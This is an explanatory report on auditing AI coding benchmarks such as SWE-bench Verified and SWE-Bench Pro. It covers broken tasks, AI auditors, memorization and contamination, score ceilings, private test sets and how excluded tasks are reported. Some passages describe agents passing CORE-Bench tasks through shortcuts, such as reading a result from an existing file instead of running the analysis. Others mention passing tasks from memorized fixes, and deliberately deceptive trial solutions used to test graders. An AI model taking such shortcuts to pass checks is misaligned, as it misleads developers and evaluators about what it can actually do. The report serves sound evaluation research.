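OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the 731 public tasks. Its automatic filter, which relied partly on models' attempts, flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task that specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two.

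The 74% overlap that OpenAI reports between people and agents refers to the kind of fault, not to which tasks are broken. The totals imply that both sides judged between 163 and 200 of the same tasks broken, so they agreed on whether a task was broken for between 57% and 83% of the 286. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because OpenAI says "not broken" was never the most common human label on a flagged task. Some of this agreement may be due to the engineers being able to consult the machine analysis before assigning a label.

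The engineers were stricter than the agents and more often gave a task several labels. Part of the difference may come from the agents' access to each project's code. Neither count is reliable enough to check the other against.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. Faults in the instructions or the tests account for 212 of these tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. The total is higher largely because 228 of the repairs concerned the grading setup, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests instead of the relevant ones, and another 15 fixed no fault.

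### What AI auditors add

AI auditors are cheap enough to read every task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks by five models for under $15. At the $50 an hour assumed earlier, three 27-minute human reviews of each task would cost about $3,400 in total.

AI auditors can also find mismatches that people miss. Tu and colleagues audited ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed in several rounds. They found 12 faults, and the creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions specify a data file recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads one recorded at 100 hertz. Another task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checks for the drugs' names. In the bioinformatics tasks, the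 five models together identified 83.3% of the 24 problems that experts had found independently.

The evidence for other benchmarks is weaker. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The agent flagged both the pylint and the SymPy task without reading OpenAI's post. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently proposed repairs for 21 problems, and the agent found 14 of these. It also reported 10 problems that matched none of the repairs. Some of those may be real, since the maintainers' list was incomplete, but the 25.7% is only a rough estimate.

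People also have to check AI audits for false alarms. Engineers working with Dan and colleagues reviewed 200 tasks that AI-assisted audits had flagged and rejected the flags on 45. In 26 of those cases, the auditor had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution. The false alarm rate also varies by model. In Aggarwal and Hu's test, GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone flagged 4%. Given these error rates, AI auditors are more useful for choosing which tasks people should examine than for discarding tasks without human review.

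### Auditing with the models under test

Choosing tasks for review because certain models fail them can favour those models. Suppose that 1,000 tasks are all sound, and that models A and B each fail 100, including 50 that both fail. Reviewers examine only A's failures and wrongly discard 20% of them. A then fails 80 of the remaining 980 tasks and B fails about 90, so A leads by about one percentage point although the models are equally good. The same bias arises when every discarded task is faulty, because reviewers remove tasks whose tests unfairly reject A's solutions but never see those whose tests unfairly reject only B's.

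Dan and colleagues used failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to look for faulty tasks, and Opus 5 then scored highest on the revised benchmark, at 99.4%. This is weak evidence of bias toward the models used, because GPT-5.6 Sol came only sixth, the failed runs led to flags on just 54 tasks, and a final review covered the whole set. But third-placed Kimi K3 was 1.9 points behind Opus 5, or about 12 tasks, so even a small bias could affect the ranking of the top models.

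Reviewing failures from several developers' models, together with some passes, would reduce this bias. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined both passes and failures when they revised CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce published research from its code. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as reading a result from an existing file instead of running the analysis. Agents that use a shortcut usually pass, so a review of failures alone would probably have missed most of the shortcuts.

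An AI judge may introduce a similar bias. If the judge and the agent come from the same model family, both may interpret a vague issue the same way, and the judge may miss other reasonable readings. Aggarwal and Hu used judges from two companies, which should reduce this risk.

### Why did three annotators miss so much?

The 2024 annotators saw the issue text, the developers' fix and the tests, but no attempted solutions. To notice an unfair test, they had to imagine a correct solution different from the developers' fix. When a strong model writes such a solution and the tests reject it, the fault is much easier to see. This explanation is an inference, since none of these audits compared annotators with and without access to attempted solutions.

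Experiments with AI auditors give some support to the idea that attempts at a task reveal faults that checking the task alone misses. Dan and colleagues had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference fix, and a person reviewed the results. This process flagged 161 tasks. A separate audit of failed runs flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had not flagged. Wang and colleagues also found more problems when their auditor could read recorded attempts. Tu and colleagues had mixed results on the bioinformatics tasks, but in ScienceAgentBench one of their models found 11 of the 12 confirmed faults with attempts and 10 without. Nadgir and colleagues report that weaker agents had not got far enough in the CORE-Bench tasks to run into the errors.

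But many of these faults can be found without attempted solutions. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw none and still flagged 117 tasks that three annotators had accepted. In the pylint task, a reader can find the fault just by noticing that the tests import a name the issue text doesn't contain.

The 2024 annotators had already studied the developers' fix, which may have made such details harder to notice. Tu and colleagues call a similar problem among benchmark creators "solution fixation". Showing the fix to Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges changed only five of 138 verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same prompt did, but people may be more easily influenced.

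Asking someone to solve the task without seeing the fix avoids this problem and produces a solution to run against the tests. Dan and colleagues did this for the instructions they repaired. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the repair was acceptable only if that solution passed the hidden tests. One passing solution is limited evidence, however. If the tests reject 30% of reasonable solutions, a single engineer will pass 70% of the time, and three engineers will all pass 34% of the time.

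## How long does a published verified subset stay useful?

A verified subset can lose its value even if the annotators missed nothing. Its tasks or their solutions can enter the training data of later models (contamination). Scores also rise, and once the best models fail few sound tasks, any faulty tasks that remain cause a growing share of the failures. SWE-bench Verified was exposed to both problems because its tasks and solutions were public from the start, it has only 500 tasks, and its scores became a standard part of model launches. OpenAI stopped using it 18 months after releasing it.

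### Tasks that models have already seen

A SWE-bench solution can enter a model's training data through the benchmark's own files, which include the project's fix, or through the project itself, because the fix is now part of Django's or SymPy's public code and often appears in release notes. A model developer can keep the benchmark files out of training by filtering for a canary string, a unique marker placed in a file so that it can be found easily. Neither this filter nor checking the tasks by hand keeps out the copy of the fix in the project's own code.

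For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the benchmark's tasks. It used an older model, GPT-5, to prompt each of them about every task for up to 15 turns, changing the approach between turns. GPT-5 had the issue text, the fix and the tests, so a second model checked the strongest cases of apparent memorization to make sure GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the issue text for at least some tasks.

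OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so the results don't show which company's models remember the most. Some examples are also stronger evidence of memorization than others. Gemini gave the new username pattern and its line numbers in Django when the prompt contained little more than the task's ID, which is hard to explain without memorization. Claude quoted lines that a fix had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library, but it could have learned them from Astropy's code without seeing SWE-bench. GPT-5.2 produced the right fix from a fragment of the issue text, but that fragment nearly specifies the code.

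Recalling a task doesn't prove that memory raised the score, since the model might have solved the task anyway. OpenAI reports evidence that models which had seen the tasks were more likely to succeed. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an earlier study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which used two older sets of programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with a performance gap of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may arise because common kinds of exercise are also easier.

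### Passing a task that should be impossible

Passing a faulty task is stronger evidence of contamination than passing a sound one. Suppose a model that has never seen the solutions passes a sound task 80% of the time and a faulty one 5% of the time, while a model that remembers them passes either one 95% of the time. Remembering the solution then makes a pass about 1.2 times as likely on the sound task and 19 times as likely on the faulty one.

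GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue text. The model's written reasoning includes the guess that `edit_only` was added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, and that the code it is working on might predate the parameter. An engineer working on the issue at the time could not have known this.

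The strength of this evidence depends on how easily a model could guess the missing detail. A model would not guess the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning by chance, but it might well name a function `get_annotation` because the name describes what the function does. A stronger model will also infer more from the surrounding code. One pass on a faulty task therefore proves little, but a long run of passes on tasks with arbitrary requirements is hard to explain by guessing or inference.

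These passes can greatly distort a comparison between models. Thirty-one tasks account for 6.2 points on a set of 500, so a model that passed all of them would lead an equally able model that passed none by more than the 5.6 points that SWE-bench Verified can usually detect. A significance test would probably confirm the lead, because the models' results on these tasks do differ, even though the difference comes from memory. Contamination can also raise scores on sound tasks, where it is much harder to notice.

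### Scores near the ceiling

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the maximum possible score would be 83.6%, which the best models had almost reached.

Later models scored well above that figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives scores of 95% and 95.5%. The ceiling was therefore less strict than the audit suggested. But if the audit's labels are correct, every model above 83.6% got part of its score by meeting requirements that the task text doesn't state, and the score doesn't show how much of that came from skill and how much from memory.

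SWE-Bench Pro saturated faster. OpenAI reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, but the engineers in OpenAI's audit judged 249 broken, so the model must pass at least 105 of those. Lax tests, which are easy to pass, were the main problem in about 69 of the broken tasks. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault. Contamination may explain some of those passes, but OpenAI had found much less of it on SWE-Bench Pro, so the engineers may also have judged some tasks broken that a strong model can work out.

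GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, is also close to its ceiling. Anthropic called it saturated after Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, and plans to stop reporting it. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, still includes it, with six models scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. At scores around 95%, running each model once on 198 questions will usually detect a gap of about 4.3 points. The six scores span only 3.4 points, so they can't reliably separate even the highest-scoring model from the lowest.

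### OpenAI's changing advice

In August 2024, OpenAI offered SWE-bench Verified as a replacement for the older SWE-bench sets. On 23 February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the subset, urged other developers to stop too, and recommended the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. It argued that SWE-Bench Pro was less contaminated, since the same questioning procedure had found fewer and milder cases there and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

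OpenAI audited the tasks of SWE-Bench Pro only after recommending it. In July 2026, it retracted the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. These faults were already present when OpenAI endorsed the benchmark and did not develop with age. A search for contamination can't find them, so anyone choosing a successor to an old benchmark has to check its tasks for faults as well as contamination.

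OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because developers wrote the issues and tests on GitHub to work with each other, and the issues often don't match the tests. It did not name a public set as the next standard.

### How developers and evaluators treat the scores in late 2026

AI developers differ on whether to keep reporting older benchmarks. The coding results in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement cover newer sets such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, along with a private set of database migration tasks, but omit SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic's June system card still reports both older benchmarks and refers readers to an earlier card for its memorization screening, which looks for answers that a model may have recalled.

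OpenAI had itself reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for GPT-5.5 in April. According to Ganhotra, the score came with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and Anthropic added a similar warning to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. Labs are being honest when they add such notes, but buyers can't work out from them how many points to subtract for memorization.

Independent evaluators also differ in how they treat SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI keeps its results online despite the "Flawed" label, and Vals AI still scores new models on all 500 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) ranks coding agents with an index that draws on Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA. GPT-6 Astra scored 67 on that index, about the same as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. An index can continue after dropping an ageing component, but its scores from before and after the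 change are not comparable.

### Private tasks and fresh tasks

Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for the benchmark, with 24 made public and 76 kept private. Each is a new change request for an existing open-source project, with a sealed reference solution, so knowing the project's later history should help a model much less than it does on SWE-bench. Nearly half of the tasks also come with trial solutions, some correct but unusual and others lazy or deliberately deceptive. The grader must classify these correctly, which tests for unfair and lax grading before any model is scored.

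Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further by using code licensed from companies and never made public. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and giving each agent eight attempts at each one can't make up for that.

Another approach is to replace the tasks regularly. ArXivMath publishes new problems every month, drawn from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on only the March and April 2026 problems to avoid overlap with the model's training data. The table shows how small private and fresh sets tend to be. Its last column gives the standard error of a 50% score after one pass-or-fail attempt at each task.

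| Set | Why models should not have seen the tasks | Tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No protection | 500 | 2.2 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, held-out part | Unpublished tasks | 76 | 5.7 |
| ArXivMath, March and April 2026 | Newer than the training data | 71 | 5.9 |
| RiemannBench | Private problems | 25 | 10.0 |
| Real-SWE | Private company code | 10 | 15.8 |

Repeated attempts and partial credit make the real errors somewhat smaller, but keeping tasks secret still makes scores noticeably less precise. On all 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, with five runs per model, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, and Pigott found no significant difference.

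Models can score much lower on newer tasks. OpenAI worried that exposure to old software vulnerabilities had affected results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new set, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new tasks may be harder, so these drops don't measure contamination. But the new set can still show whether a later model improves on Astra, which already has the maximum score on the original.

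Replacing a subset also means paying for the checking again. The 2024 check of SWE-bench took an estimated 2,265 hours, or about $113,000 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. That comes to about $75,000 a year if such a set lasts 18 months, and about $170,000 a year if it lasts eight. Either sum is large for a university group, though small for a leading AI company. The pace of replacement shows little sign of slowing. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as appearing and being solved "with clockwork regularity".

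Outsiders also have to trust the owner of a private set. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing its contents or how they were checked. Releasing part of the set, as Pigott did, helps only a little. If reviewers found no faults in 24 randomly chosen tasks, up to about 12% of the whole set could still be faulty. A private set also doesn't stay entirely private, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the tasks there.

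### Version numbers and rescored models

After a benchmark's tasks are repaired or run differently, new scores can't be compared with old ones. Repairing FrontierMath raised one model's score by more than 30 points, so a FrontierMath score is misleading without a version number.

Changes to the test setup can matter as much as changes to the tasks. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly even though the benchmark was the same. Epoch AI called the new setup version 2.0.0, retested its most important models, and now leaves older results out of its default chart. It numbered later versions 2.0.1 to 2.0.3 because it didn't expect their changes to affect scores.

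Rescoring is the expensive part. At the June 2026 prices of $715 to $935 per run, running 20 models once on the 500 tasks would cost $14,300 to $18,700. Models that their developers have withdrawn can't be rerun. Rescoring only the important models, as Epoch AI did, is a sensible compromise, but it leaves gaps in the historical record.

### Why excluded tasks must be reported

Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. The other 16 typically have incompatible software versions or tests that need network access. Epoch AI blocks that access so that agents can't look up the solution. It expects leaving these tasks out to have little effect on scores, partly because 11 of the 16 had been solved at least once in another evaluator's runs.

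Without such details, a reader can calculate only a range for the score on the full set. If an evaluator leaves out *k* of *N* tasks, the range is *k*/*N* wide, because the model might have failed or passed all of them. That is 3.2 points for the 16 tasks that Epoch AI left out and 4.6 points for the 23 that OpenAI left out when it tested GPT-5. A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks corresponds to between 71.4% and 76.0% on all 500. The extremes are unlikely, but the range is nearly as wide as the six-point gain that the best models made in the six months before the audit.

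How far a score can be trusted depends on why tasks were excluded as well as how many. Anthropic left 34 of 200 tasks out of ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version, so the score on all 200 could fall anywhere within a 17-point range. But Anthropic states that it dropped a task if the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, a rule that doesn't depend on how any model performed. If an evaluator dropped tasks after seeing which ones a favoured model had failed, the number of exclusions could be the same, but the score would be far less trustworthy.

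### An audit record for every score

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard score come with an audit record. The record would state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the record would also give the score on that part. Ganhotra wants the same rule to apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

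The second score would take little work to calculate if auditors published a label for each task. OpenAI published these labels for its 2024 check, but Ganhotra points out that it released only the findings of its 2026 audits. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 398 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test. Without the labels, its score on the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty could be anywhere from 75.6% to 95.2%, depending on how many of its 102 failures were on the other 82. Anyone with a list of those 82 tasks and the task-by-task results could calculate the exact score in minutes, without running the model again.

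A second score that leaves out the faulty tasks has limits. OpenAI's 2026 audit did not cover 362 of the 418 remaining tasks, so some of those may be faulty too. Removing faulty tasks also does not fix contamination in the sound ones.

Full disclosure can speed up contamination. A public list of the details that hidden tests require reveals answers to the faulty tasks, and later models may train on it. OpenAI's audit already includes two such details, the names `get_annotation` and `edit_only`. A list that only marks each task as sound or faulty would reveal much less and still let readers compute the second score. Reviewers who agree to keep the explanations private could receive them, but other readers would then have to take the labels on trust.
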